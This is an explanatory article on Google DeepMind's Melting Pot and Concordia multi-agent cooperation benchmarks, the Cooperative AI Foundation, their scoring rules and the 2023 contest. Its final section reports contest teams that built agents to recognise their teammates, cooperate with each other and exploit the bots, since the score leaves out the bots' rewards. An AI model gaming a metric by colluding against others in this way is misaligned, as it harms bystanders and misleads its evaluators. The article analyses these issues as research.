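# Melting Pot and Concordia: Google DeepMind's open multi-agent research tools and the philanthropically funded research around them

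## The two tools, the foundation and the question about them

Melting Pot and Concordia are open-source software suites for testing how artificial agents behave toward one another. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, released Melting Pot in 2021 and Concordia in 2023. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation in AI, helped build an international contest around each tool, for Melting Pot in 2023 and Concordia in 2024. The foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored both contests, which were part of NeurIPS, one of the largest annual machine learning conferences.

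Google DeepMind supplied the testing tools, a charity with its own money and mission helped run the tests, and researchers elsewhere built the agents. This arrangement can be seen as a partnership or as a way for one company to shape what other people study. Deciding which description fits better requires some background on what the tools test and what the charity wanted from them.

### Mixed-motive settings

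Both contests used mixed-motive settings, in which agents' interests partly conflict and partly overlap, so cooperation benefits them but is hard to achieve. Suppose two skippers, A and B, fish the same lake, and each can either hold back or overfish. The table gives illustrative earnings for a season, with A's listed first.

| | B holds back | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
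| **A overfishes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A earns 5 by overfishing and 3 by holding back. If B overfishes, A earns 1 by overfishing and nothing by holding back. A does better by overfishing either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so if each skipper acts only in their own interest, both overfish and earn 1 when they could have earned 3. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. It is the simplest social dilemma, a mixed-motive setting in which each agent gains by defecting (here, overfishing) but all are worse off if all defect than if none do.

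Chess players' interests don't overlap, since one player's win is the other's loss, while a team whose members all share one reward has no conflict. Most situations in life fall between these extremes, and not all of them resemble the lake example. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) also count bargaining problems as mixed-motive in *Melting Pot Contest*, their account of the 2023 contest. For example, two skippers might both want a fishing quota and still get none, because each holds out for a different split.

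The table also leaves out repeated seasons and the number of boats. Skippers who meet every season can make their restraint depend on what the other did last year, which makes reciprocity and punishment possible. When many boats fish the lake, one that overfishes may do little harm, but a dozen that overfish empty it. Trivedi and colleagues give this as a reason to test the same agent in both small and large numbers.

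### Agents, benchmarks and held-out tests

The two tools test different kinds of agent. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts toward the actions that earned more. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents this way in a shared world, so each agent's learning keeps changing the problem the others face. A language-model agent combines a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with scaffolding, which is code that handles memory, reasoning steps and prompts. The older reinforcement-learning agents typically start from nothing and have to discover cooperation through reward, whereas a language model has already learned from a great deal of human writing about promises, bargains and grudges.

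A benchmark is a fixed set of tests with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare methods directly. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) wrote that multi-agent reinforcement learning had no broadly accepted benchmark, and they thought this had held the field back. A research contest adds a deadline, a public ranking and usually a prize. Entrants submit agents, and the organisers run them all through the same tests.

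Good benchmarks also keep some tests back. A program that has merely memorised its practice photographs will label them perfectly and fail on new ones, so researchers score it on photographs it has never processed. A test of cooperation should likewise place agents among others they did not train with. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, warn that agents who train together can adapt so closely to one another's habits that their apparent progress disappears when they meet unfamiliar agents. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a maker of self-driving cars, which cannot know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority of the traffic or most of it, and needs them to behave well in both cases.

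Melting Pot is a suite of small game worlds in which researchers train agents by multi-agent reinforcement learning and then test them among unfamiliar agents. Each test, called a scenario, puts a fixed number of focal agents (the ones under evaluation) into a substrate (the world and its rules) with a background population of agents that the organisers built.

Concordia is a software library for simulations in which language-model agents describe their intended actions in ordinary English. A component called the game master, after the storyteller in tabletop games like Dungeons & Dragons, determines what happens as a result and sends each agent a description of what that agent observes.

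The tools began with different purposes. Leibo and colleagues designed Melting Pot as a benchmark from the start. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) presents Concordia as a general tool for simulating social life, with examples including a small-town election and a dispute over damaged property. Concordia became a cooperation benchmark only with the 2024 contest.

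### The foundation and its aim

Allan Dafoe and five co-authors (listed by the University of Waterloo) announced the foundation on 4 May 2021 in a commentary in the journal *Nature*, ten weeks before Melting Pot appeared. They complained that AI research had long treated the typical problem as one machine alone in a world without other agents. Where researchers did study several agents, the best-known results came from games of pure conflict such as chess, Go and poker, which are "vanishingly rare in the real world" (quoted in The Living Library's *Cooperative AI*). Melting Pot was an answer to much the same complaint. The foundation and the tool had no formal connection yet, but the people behind them overlapped. DeepMind's Thore Graepel, for example, was an author of both the commentary and the Melting Pot paper.

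The Cooperative AI Foundation began with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations, so it did not start as an offshoot of Google. The funder later became Polaris Ventures and is now Macroscopic Ventures, according to successive versions of the *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Its priorities include reducing existential risks from conflict, and it gave away around $30 million in 2025, according to the forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry, which also lists early investments in Anthropic, a competitor of Google DeepMind.

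The foundation exists to fund and encourage research that makes advanced AI more "cooperatively intelligent" in a way that benefits everyone. For the contests, the organisers used a working definition of cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and with many partners. Trivedi and colleagues adapted it from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, adding other agents and their welfare.

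These additions cause some trouble, as the fishing table shows. A skipper who overfishes while the other holds back gets 5 instead of 3, but the two boats' total falls from 6 to 5, so an agent can advance its own goals while reducing social welfare. Anyone who wants to measure cooperative intelligence with a single number must either score both halves of the definition or choose situations in which an agent can do well for itself only by cooperating. The definition doesn't specify which approach to take, or which environments and partners count. On its website, the Cooperative AI Foundation describes cooperative intelligence more loosely as the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, and adds that defining those skills fully will take further research. The contest organisers therefore had to build a specific definition into their code before the field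 had agreed on one.

The foundation also worried early on that better cooperators might be more dangerous. A skipper who can make a believable promise to hold back can also make a believable threat to ruin the lake unless B hands over half the catch. Skill at reading other people helps with both compromise and lying. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, an early research agenda for the field, already noted that some cooperative capabilities are close to coercive ones. The foundation therefore aims for "differential progress", meaning research that advances cooperative skills more than it advances skills equally useful for deception or coercion.

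In March 2022, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar series *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that nobody could know whether differential progress was happening without a rigorous way to define and measure it. The work they presented was at an early stage. A high score on a benchmark like Melting Pot, an obvious candidate for such a measure, does not by itself show whether an agent got there by honest bargaining or by manipulation. Trivedi and colleagues qualify their statement of the contest's purpose, saying they want to advance the differentially useful skills "to the extent that this is possible".

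### From 2021 to 2026

The main events run as follows.

- May 2021: Dafoe and colleagues announce the foundation in *Nature*.
- July 2021: DeepMind releases Melting Pot, with 21 substrates and over 85 scenarios. In their launch post, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Melting Pot*, hope that it will become "a standard benchmark".
- November 2022: Agapiou and colleagues publish Melting Pot 2.0, with over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios, most of them mixed-motive.
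- August to December 2023: the Melting Pot contest opens on 31 August and ends with NeurIPS in December. In the same December, Google DeepMind publishes the Concordia paper.
- September to December 2024: the Concordia contest runs, again ending at NeurIPS.
- July 2025: Google DeepMind brings out Concordia 2.0, which Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026) date to 4 July. Users can now assemble a game master from interchangeable parts, just as they assemble an agent. Evaluation becomes one of three intended uses, beside storytelling and social simulation, in the scheme of Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*.
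- June 2026: the foundation opens a call for research proposals worth up to $10 million, with Google DeepMind among its partners, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* explains. Test environments for interacting agents are one of four priorities.

### Two readings

On the partnership reading, Google DeepMind contributed tools that others lacked and would have struggled to build, and it shared control over what was done with them. Leibo and colleagues compare making a single test environment to designing a new computer game, which few university groups would have the resources to do dozens of times. Anyone can install Melting Pot with one command, and Google DeepMind supplies instructions for extending it. Concordia has a permissive licence and should work with any language model that produces text, according to the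 copy of its documentation at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Vezhnevets and colleagues called the library an "open invitation to the scientific community" to help work out the norms of a new research method. The foundation ran the first contest with researchers from Google DeepMind and MIT, and others from UC Berkeley and University College London joined for the second.

The other reading is that the tools let one company set the agenda for others. Agenda setting happens when a tool's design, cost or rewards change which questions outsiders study, whether or not anyone intends it. The tools' makers were open about wanting some such effect. Leibo and colleagues list "channeling competition between research groups" among the benefits of a good benchmark. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios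 Using Concordia*, write that the 2024 contest's protocol communicated "the designers' preferences" to participants. The Cooperative AI Foundation wanted this effect too. One aim on its *Cooperative AI Contest* page for 2023 was to "build consensus on metrics for cooperation", and the foundation repeated the aim in 2024 in nearly the same words. None of this is sinister, because benchmarks are meant to change what researchers work on.

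The readings are also less opposed than they sound, because partners can set an agenda together and a company can set one unintentionally. They differ over whose choices outside researchers followed and how free those researchers were to choose differently. Four things are relevant to these differences.

How the tools define cooperation matters because a definition written into the code can decide which behaviour researchers look for. It also matters whether the foundation's concerns influenced that definition. What the contests reward is a separate question, because entrants build for the ranking, and a ranking rule can stop matching the definition it is supposed to serve. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave MIT $134,175 for the Melting Pot contest, but how much we can infer about its priorities from that grant depends on what else it funded. Finally, if researchers can easily rewrite a test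 they dislike, or go elsewhere without losing funding and attention, the company that wrote the test has limited power over them, whatever its intentions.

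## How Melting Pot scores cooperation

A Melting Pot score is the average reward that trained agents earn when placed with unfamiliar agents. What counts as cooperation depends mostly on which unfamiliar agents are chosen and whose rewards are included in the average.

### Clean Up

This section uses the substrate Clean Up, which was also in the 2023 contest, as its running example. Seven players share a map with an orchard and a river, and each earns 1 point for every apple they collect. The river gets dirtier at a constant rate. Apples grow more slowly as pollution rises, and beyond a certain level they stop growing. A player can clean only the patch of river just in front of them, so cleaning means leaving the orchard and collecting no apples for a while. Players can also "zap" one another with a beam that removes the target from the game for 50 steps.

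Every player has an incentive to stay in the orchard while somebody else cleans. Players have to contribute something, rather than limit what they take as the skippers did in the fishing example, and those who don't contribute can still eat. According to Agapiou and colleagues, apples grow at the best rate when two players clean at once, so a well-organised group could keep two in the river and five in the orchard.

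The agents start without knowing the rules. Each receives an 88-by-88-pixel image of a small area, extending nine rows ahead and one behind, and has to learn by trial and error that apples bring reward. Learning that cleaning leads to reward is much harder, because the apples appear later, in another place, and may go to another player.

### Training, then testing among strangers

Researchers can use the substrate as much as they like during training. They can pool the agents' rewards or let each agent see what the others observe, although this extra information is unavailable during the test. Agapiou and colleagues describe their training policy as "anything goes", as long as nobody trains on the test scenarios. Training produces a focal population, a set of agents that the software can draw from.

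In the test, the software fills some player slots with focal agents and the rest with members of the background population, which Leibo and colleagues call bots. The focal agents have trained in the environment with the orchard and the river, but never with these bots. They can react to what they observe during an episode, but they receive no further training.

In resident mode, focal agents outnumber bots, and the scenario usually tests whether a group's cooperation survives a few unfamiliar individuals. Scenarios where bots outnumber focal agents are in visitor mode, which often tests whether a newcomer can recognise the majority's conventions and fit in. The table describes four of Melting Pot 2.0's nine Clean Up scenarios, with the behaviour that Agapiou and colleagues recommend for the focal agents.

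| Focal agents | Bots | What the bots do | What works well for the focal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Spend much of their time cleaning and rarely eat | Eat and leave the cleaning to the bots |
| 4 | 3 | Eat and never clean | All clean together, then eat |
| 6 | 1 | Cleans when at least two others are cleaning | Have at least two agents clean some of the time |
| 2 | 5 | Clean when at least three others are cleaning | Help to get the cleaning started, then eat |

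No fixed habit does well in all four. An agent that always cleans wastes time among altruists, and a group of agents that never clean gets little to eat among free riders. Among the altruists, eating without cleaning is best for the group as well as the agent, because these bots leave most of the apples for others.

The software draws each focal agent independently, which makes a fixed division of labour risky. Suppose a team trains seven agents, two that only clean and five that only pick apples, and the seven do very well together. But in the scenario with three free-riding bots, the software draws four agents at random from the seven, and the same agent can be drawn more than once. The chance of drawing no cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or about 26%, and in those episodes the orchard eventually stops producing. Leibo and colleagues intended this penalty because they wanted agents that could take on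 whichever job the situation required, and they accepted that some efficient specialists would score badly.

### How the designers make the bots

The bots are themselves reinforcement-learning agents, and making one takes three stages. A designer first decides how the bot should behave, for example by cleaning only when others clean. The game software tracks events such as one player zapping another or eating an apple, and the designer can attach special rewards to these events. The bot therefore has an easier task than the focal agents, which have to learn from the picture and the game's ordinary reward.

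The designers then trained the bots. To make bots that never zap anyone, they penalized every zap. For another substrate, where players choose which colour of berry to plant, they trained a wider set of bots and selected those that tended more strongly to plant green. Focal agents could then visit a society with a green-planting convention.

When a behaviour is too complicated to train with a single reward, the designers train a "puppet", one neural network that can pursue several simple goals, such as cleaning or eating, and switch between them on command. A short script issues the commands, in the form "if this event happens, activate that behaviour". This method produced the Clean Up bots that wait for others to clean. Agapiou and colleagues call a bot "suspicious" if it waits for three cleaners instead of two, and "nice" if it starts by cleaning for at least 200 steps, whatever the others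 do. They took the term "nice" from Robert Axelrod's work on the prisoner's dilemma.

Finally, the designers run each candidate bot for 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and reject it if it doesn't behave as they trained it to. Because the test doesn't involve people, it can't show whether the intended behavior resembles how people would treat a stranger who shirks.

The builders' ideas about social life enter the benchmark here and affect what agents can earn by cooperating. The substrate Coins is an especially clear example. Two players collect coins, and each player has a colour. Collecting any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2. In one scenario the bot always collects only its own colour, and Agapiou and colleagues note that the focal agent maximises its score by taking everything. In other scenarios the bot retaliates, after a single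 offence or after three within 150 steps, and the focal agent does best by leaving the bot's coins alone. The substrate and scoring rule are the same in both cases, so cooperating raises the focal agent's score in the second only because the designers built a bot that punishes defection.

### The formulas

Let $R_i$ be player $i$'s expected return, meaning the total reward that the player would collect in an episode, averaged over chance. A scenario has $N$ players, of whom $m$ are focal. The main Melting Pot score for the scenario is the focal return:

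$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{focal}} R_i$$

The bots' rewards don't appear in it. Leibo and colleagues introduced this measure in 2021, two years before the contest. For the contest, Trivedi and colleagues, who included Jesse Clifton and Lewis Hammond of the foundation, defined two further quantities. Social welfare is the sum over everybody, bots included:

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

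Cooperative intelligence is the focal return averaged over a distribution of scenarios:

$$CI(F) = \int \bar{R}(F(M)\mid S)\,dP(S)$$

Here $F$ is a training method, $F(M)$ is the focal population it produces on substrate $M$, $S$ is a scenario, and $P$ sets each scenario's weight. With a finite list of equally weighted scenarios, the integral is an ordinary average.

The contest's working definition has two parts, achieving one's own goals and promoting social welfare, but the formula for $CI$ includes only the first. Social welfare comes in through $P$, because the organisers used only scenarios in which an agent can do both. This guarantees that an agent can score well by cooperating, but it may score better by cooperating less.

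### A constructed example

The following numbers are invented to show how far the score and social welfare can diverge. Two focal agents visit five bots in Clean Up, the same group sizes as in one of the scenarios above. Population A lets the bots do the cleaning, takes most of the apples and zaps bots that come into the orchard. Population B does its share of the cleaning and leaves enough apples for everyone.

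| | Each focal agent earns | Each bot earns | Focal return | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Population A** | 20 | 2 | 20 | 2 × 20 + 5 × 2 = 50 |
| **Population B** | 15 | 15 | 15 | 7 × 15 = 105 |

Population A ranks first, although the seven players together earn less than half as much with A as they do with B. Trivedi and colleagues chose to measure welfare as the sum of the players' returns for simplicity. B also scores higher on the two alternatives they mention: Nash welfare, which multiplies the returns, and Rawlsian welfare, which considers only the worst-off player.

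The size of the problem depends on the mode. With six focal agents and one bot, the focal return covers six of the seven players, so a population can't raise its score much at the bot's expense. In visitor mode, where newcomers are supposed to fit in with their hosts, two focal agents join five bots, and the score leaves out the five bots' returns.

Agapiou and colleagues say they didn't use everyone's total reward because they wanted one measure that works across the suite. Melting Pot includes purely competitive games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so the total is always zero and uninformative. This is a good reason for a general benchmark, but a weaker one for a contest on cooperation whose four substrates were all mixed-motive.

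The focal return does not measure how the bots fare, so in 2021 Leibo and colleagues proposed the bots' average return as a secondary measure. It could reveal "side effects" on bystanders and perhaps hint at how agents would affect people. They also proposed measuring how equally rewards are distributed among the bots. Agapiou and colleagues add that the focal return does not account for distribution within the focal group either. In an orchard with defensible rooms, agents who took turns harvesting might collect as much as agents who shut the others out, with far less inequality, but their score would be no higher.

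Results from 2021 show something like the constructed example in real agents. Leibo and colleagues trained a "prosocial" version of each algorithm, in which the agents shared their rewards. Overall, these versions scored lower than the self-interested ones, yet the bots that met them earned more on average, a benefit the main score doesn't show. The comparison of the bots' earnings left out purely competitive games and resident mode. Part of the lower score reflects real weaknesses. Prosocial agents had practised only with other cooperators, so defectors could exploit them in some games, and sharing rewards makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped.

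### Turning rewards into comparable scores

A return of 20 might be excellent in one substrate and poor in another, so the designers rescale returns before averaging them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar{R} - \bar{R}_{\text{worst}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{best}} - \bar{R}_{\text{worst}}}$$

In the two Melting Pot papers, the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst agent often acts at random, and the best is often an "exploiter" that trains directly on the test scenario, an advantage that focal agents lack. The contest fixed 0 and 1 at the worst and best baseline results from Melting Pot 2.0, so a new entry could score above 1. If the worst baseline in the constructed example had earned 5 and the best 15, Population A would score (20 − 5) / (15 − 5) = 1.5 and Population B exactly 1.

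The rescaled scores are only as reliable as their reference points. Agapiou and colleagues list more than a dozen scenarios in which the exploiter they first trained did no better than the random agent, including the Clean Up scenario with three free riders. A selfish learner apparently can't work out how to sustain the orchard there, even when it trains on the test scenario itself. When the upper reference point is that low, ordinary agents get inflated scores.

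In Coins, the random agent sets the lower reference point, and its return is so negative that every trained agent seems to do well. But Agapiou and colleagues inspected the trained agents' behaviour and found that none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the others because it mostly stayed out of the way of a competent bot. A high score in a single scenario can therefore mean very little until somebody checks what the agents did.

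### From the 2021 suite to Melting Pot 2.0

The 2022 edition (version 2.0.0) replaced all the original substrates, bots and scenarios with new versions, according to the release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, so scores from the two editions aren't directly comparable.

| | Melting Pot (2021) | Melting Pot 2.0 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Substrates | 21 | over 50 |
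| Scenarios | about 85 | over 250 |
| Players with different roles | limited support | full support |
| Training runs per algorithm and substrate | 1 | 3 |
| Algorithms, best average score first | V-MPO, OPRE, A3C | ACB, V-MPO, OPRE |

Roles let players in the same game have different tastes or abilities. In the berry-planting game, by default, half of the sixteen players now prefer red berries and half prefer green, so they disagree about which colour to plant, though everyone gains if one colour dominates.

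In 2021, Leibo and colleagues also included a "universalization" mode, in which copies of a single agent fill every slot, to test what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent. It exposed agents that relied on others to do a particular job. Leibo and colleagues conceded that it was a weaker test of generalisation, since researchers could easily build it into training. But with no bots in the game, the focal return is social welfare divided by the number of players, so the conflict in the constructed example can't arise. Agapiou and colleagues don't include this mode in their account of the 2.0 protocol, and Google DeepMind now lists only the other two aims for the suite: performing well across social situations and interacting effectively with unfamiliar individuals.

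The baseline results changed too. V-MPO and A3C are general reinforcement-learning algorithms, while OPRE was designed specifically with multi-agent settings in mind. ACB is A3C with a new name and an added component that rescales rewards so that the same training settings work in games with large and small payoffs. V-MPO already had this component in 2021, and Agapiou and colleagues think it is the main reason ACB moved from last place to first. If they are right, the ranking reflects routine engineering more than social skill. They warn against using it to judge the algorithms, since they hadn't tuned each one carefully.

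In both editions, self-interested agents did better overall than prosocial ones, but only the prosocial versions learned to do significantly better than random in Clean Up. In the 2022 results, prosocial agents also did best in several other social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that an agent good at the whole suite would have to balance self-interest and concern for others according to the circumstances. None of their baselines came close to that, and in the cooking games, rock-paper-scissors and capture the flag, the agents scored near random with unfamiliar players. The cooking results are worse than those in earlier research partly because Agapiou and colleagues left out the extra training rewards that other researchers commonly use in those games.

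### Who maintains the suite

Google DeepMind hosts the official Melting Pot repository on GitHub. On the front page, it promises to maintain the suite and extend it "in the coming years", but also states that Melting Pot is "not an officially supported Google product". The release record suggests that it has kept maintaining the suite but has mostly stopped extending it.

Ecosyste.ms lists fourteen tagged versions of Melting Pot, from July 2021 to version 2.4.0 on 19 December 2024. They were published from two accounts that, judging by their names, belong to John Agapiou and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán, who worked on both Melting Pot papers. The last release to add a substrate came out in December 2022. The last to add scenarios, in June 2024, added those from the 2023 contest. According to its release notes, two of the contest scenarios had errors. A Clean Up scenario used the "nice" version of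 a bot by mistake, and a scenario in another substrate duplicated the one next to it. Version 2.4.0 corrected both six months later.

Outsiders have contributed little to the official code. Ecosyste.ms counts 422 changes by 14 people, only one of whom used an academic email address, though academics may also use private ones. Anybody can propose a change through a pull request, but automated programs opened 152 of the 164 that Ecosyste.ms had counted by August 2025, and 43 of the 44 from the preceding year. The April 2024 examples in Google DeepMind's *Pull requests* are typical and propose newer versions of software that Melting Pot depends on. The pull request figures understate the work of Google DeepMind's own staff, since the project had accepted only 70 pull requests and most changes evidently arrived by another route.

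People have evidently kept using Melting Pot since 2024. MeshKore's *meltingpot* (2026), a software directory entry, dates the latest activity to 9 April 2026, without giving details, and counts 813 users who had bookmarked the project, up from 729 in August 2025. DepScope's *dm-meltingpot*, a page that tracks the installable package, shows 681 downloads a week and still lists version 2.4.0 as the newest. However, the bots that people test against are at least two years old. Leibo and colleagues had expected the suite to improve over time as its maintainers used better learning algorithms to make better bots, which depends on someone continuing to make them.

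### What the designers fixed and what they left open

Anyone who runs the standard suite accepts Google DeepMind's game worlds, rewards and bots, its choices of which parts of social life to include and how many focal agents take part, and its use of the focal return as the main score. The original designers left out language, which they describe as the largest category of existing research missing from the suite, though they say others could add it later. Without language, agents in Clean Up can't promise to take the next turn cleaning the river. They can only start cleaning, and the others may or may not respond.

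Users have much more freedom in training, where they can choose any algorithm and reward scheme. They can also write new tests. In its guide to extending the suite, Google DeepMind tells them to train new bots "however you like", save them in a standard format and add an entry that describes the scenario and gives the substrate, the number of focal agents, the number of bots and the set from which to draw them. A researcher who finds the existing bots too forgiving can therefore replace them without building a new substrate. Building a substrate takes more work and requires DeepMind Lab2D, another of the company's tools, for which Google DeepMind supplies a tutorial and ready-made components.

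The scenario entry has no field for the scoring rule, so anyone who wants the bots' welfare to count has to calculate it separately. The open licence permits this, and Leibo and colleagues showed how to do it in 2021. Getting others to adopt the change is harder, because a score on a home-made scenario, or under a different rule, can't be compared with published results until other groups run the same test.

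## The 2023 Melting Pot contest

In the 2023 contest, many research groups ran the same Melting Pot scenarios under the same scoring rule, which made their results comparable. AIcrowd (2023), which hosted the contest, listed nine organisers: four from Google DeepMind, two from MIT, and three who combined work for the Cooperative AI Foundation with posts elsewhere. All four from Google DeepMind had helped write the Melting Pot papers. Google DeepMind and the foundation also sponsored the contest.

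### The games, the money and the rules

Trivedi and colleagues chose four of Melting Pot's 50-odd substrates, looking for solvable problems that called for different kinds of cooperation.

| Substrate | Players | What the players do |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean Up** | 7 | Pick apples, which grow only if somebody cleans the river |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena** | 8 | Collect green tokens (cooperate) or red ones (defect), then meet another player for a payoff that depends on what both hold |
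| **Allelopathic Harvest** | 16 | Plant and eat berries, which ripen faster when one colour dominates, though players differ over which colour they like |
| **Territory: Rooms** | 9 | Claim walls by painting them, break into other players' rooms, and remove other players for good |

The three best teams won $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000. AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* (2023) required them to publish their code under an open-source licence to collect the money. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* (2023) also lists up to $50,000 in computing credits, $10,000 in travel grants for people from under-represented groups, and an invitation for the top performers to co-author a report. The organisers' starter code shrank each agent's view from 88 by 88 pixels to 11 by 11, which sped up training without a significant loss of performance in their own tests.

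AIcrowd asked for multi-agent reinforcement learning on its contest page, but the official rules let entrants "implement, train, and design agents in their preferred manner". A team could therefore write its agents' behaviour by hand instead of training them. Agents had no private channel during a test, so they could coordinate only through moves that everyone nearby could see.

### From 22 public scenarios to 51 hidden ones

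The contest had three phases. The last column of the table shows how many teams scored above 1, which means they beat the best published baseline.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes of each scenario | Teams | Teams above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Development** | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| **Practice generalisation** | 12 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| **Final evaluation** | 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

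During development, entrants could study the code and the bots' properties for the public scenarios, but not for the held-out ones. Each finalist then picked up to three of its earlier submissions, and its best result counted. A fully tested submission played 80 episodes of each of 51 scenarios, or 4,080 in total. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a reanalysis by five people who also worked on the contest report, adds that eight weaker submissions played only 20 episodes of each scenario.

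The held-out tests were only partly hidden. Trivedi and colleagues drew the 12 practice scenarios, three per substrate, from the final 51. Teams could submit agents twice a day for ten days and adjust them after seeing the scores. They could therefore tune their agents against almost a quarter of the final tests, although they saw only the scores and not the bots. Trivedi and colleagues also suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had expected.

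Trivedi and colleagues report over 600 participants in more than 100 teams, while the Cooperative AI Foundation counts 672 submissions from 117 teams. Participants are people and submissions are uploads, so the 600 and 672 needn't match. It is less clear why the foundation counts 117 teams that submitted while Trivedi and colleagues count 73. Uploads that failed to run may explain part of the gap. The findings about cooperation come from the 23 finalists, and mostly from the top 12.

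The organisers made two technical mistakes. In AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update*, they told entrants that the leaderboard had been using the wrong reference points to rescale returns. They expected the ranking to stay the same because every team's score would change by the same factor. That is true within a single scenario, but changing the scale of only some scenarios changes how much each one counts in the average, so teams with close scores could have swapped places. The final evaluation used the corrected scale.

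The other mistake did reach the final, whose 51 scenarios included the Clean Up test with the wrong bot and the duplicated Territory test, according to the release notes at Ecosyste.ms. The final therefore had 50 distinct tests, one of which counted twice in the Territory average. Two faulty scenarios out of 51 probably didn't change the order of the top teams, whose confidence intervals barely overlapped.

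### A hand-coded winner

Eight of the 23 finalists beat the best baseline. When Trivedi and colleagues discarded the best and worst quarters of the episodes, the teams ranked in the same order, but the gaps between them became much smaller. They call the success of the learning-based entries a sign of significant progress in multi-agent reinforcement learning. However, the winning team, Marlshmallows, had written separate rules by hand for each substrate.

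Trivedi and colleagues attribute this largely to how easily the team could improve its rules. The team watched its agents play, found a weakness and adjusted the rule responsible. The four games are simple enough for a person to understand, and Trivedi and colleagues think trained agents might have had the advantage in more complex games.

The top two teams did extremely well in a few substrates and badly in others. A team can do this and still rank highly when scores are averaged across substrates. For example, if one team scores 2.6 in one substrate and 0.6 in the other three, and another scores 1.0 in all four, the first team wins by 1.1 to 1.0 despite doing worse in three of the four.

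In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known test of cooperation, the winner came last among the eight submissions that Trivedi and colleagues profiled. Its agents were programmed to collect red tokens, which represent defection, and to take green ones only when they could see no red. In three of the six public scenarios for that game, the bots permanently stop cooperating after one or more defections, so the preference for red probably lowered its score.

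### Five ways to build an agent

The leading teams describe their methods in the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*. The table compares how five of them handled Clean Up and whether they tried to distinguish their own agents from the bots in any game.

| Team | Method | Clean Up | Own agents or bots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marlshmallows** | Hand-coded rules | Line up at a wall, send the two nearest the water to clean | Told them apart by agreed moves |
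| **monkey_king** | Hand-coded rules | Line up, count teammates, assign jobs by number | Told them apart by the line-up |
| **Tess-v1** | Reward shaping | Reward recent cleaners whenever anyone eats an apple | No method described |
| **rookie** | Cooperative learning plus some fixed strategies | Train on the group's summed reward, with a selfish bot present | Tried to, by colour and painting habits |
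| **MeltingTeam** | Independent learning | Give each agent the group's average reward, plus a bonus for cleaning | Wanted to, but found it too hard |

In Clean Up, the random draw can leave a team of specialists without a cleaner. Marlshmallows avoided this by giving all its hand-coded agents the same program. The agents walked to the west wall, stood side by side, and at step 35 each took a job based on its place in the line. Any agent that arrived late became an extra cleaner. The two original cleaners left to eat if they had seen no dirt for 20 steps or if enough other players were in the water, and returned to the river when they could find no apples.

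monkey_king's agents also counted the line. With two teammates present, one ate and the other cleaned when necessary. With three, one cleaned all the time and two ate. With four or more, there was one full-time cleaner, one part-time cleaner, and the rest ate.

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards during training to steer what an agent learns. It helps in Clean Up, where cleaning brings no reward of its own. Whenever anybody ate an apple, Tess-v1 rewarded the agents that had cleaned in the last ten steps, so that they learned where to clean as well as how. But agents can pursue the extra reward too eagerly. In Allelopathic Harvest, Tess-v1 gave its agents 1 point for zapping anyone who planted a colour other than red, and the team halved this reward for the rest of the training after the agents came to value zapping too much.

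rookie used cooperative learning, in which agents train on one combined reward and the algorithm works out how much each contributed. This assumes that everyone is on the same side. When the agents had trained without competitors, the team noticed harmful habits in Clean Up and Allelopathic Harvest, and it added computer-controlled players that collected food for themselves. An ordinary bug cost rookie more. The software that displayed the game had swapped red and blue, the team found out only on the last day, and it did poorly in Allelopathic Harvest.

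MeltingTeam trained its agents as individuals, using a staged curriculum. In Territory, one agent first learned to break walls and claim resources while the others stood idle. Then two copies of it trained together, and finally three or four. The team also tried training with the bots from the public scenarios, but this slowed the work and didn't help much.

### Friends, strangers and the focal return

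Four of these five teams either built a way to recognise their own agents or wished they had one. The focal return leaves out the bots' rewards, so a team can score higher if its agents cooperate with each other and exploit the bots. MeltingTeam described this as the ideal strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its agents couldn't tell teammates from bots in the images, so the team trained them to cooperate with everyone. rookie also wanted its agents to cooperate fully with each other, and to cooperate only weakly with the bots or defect against them.

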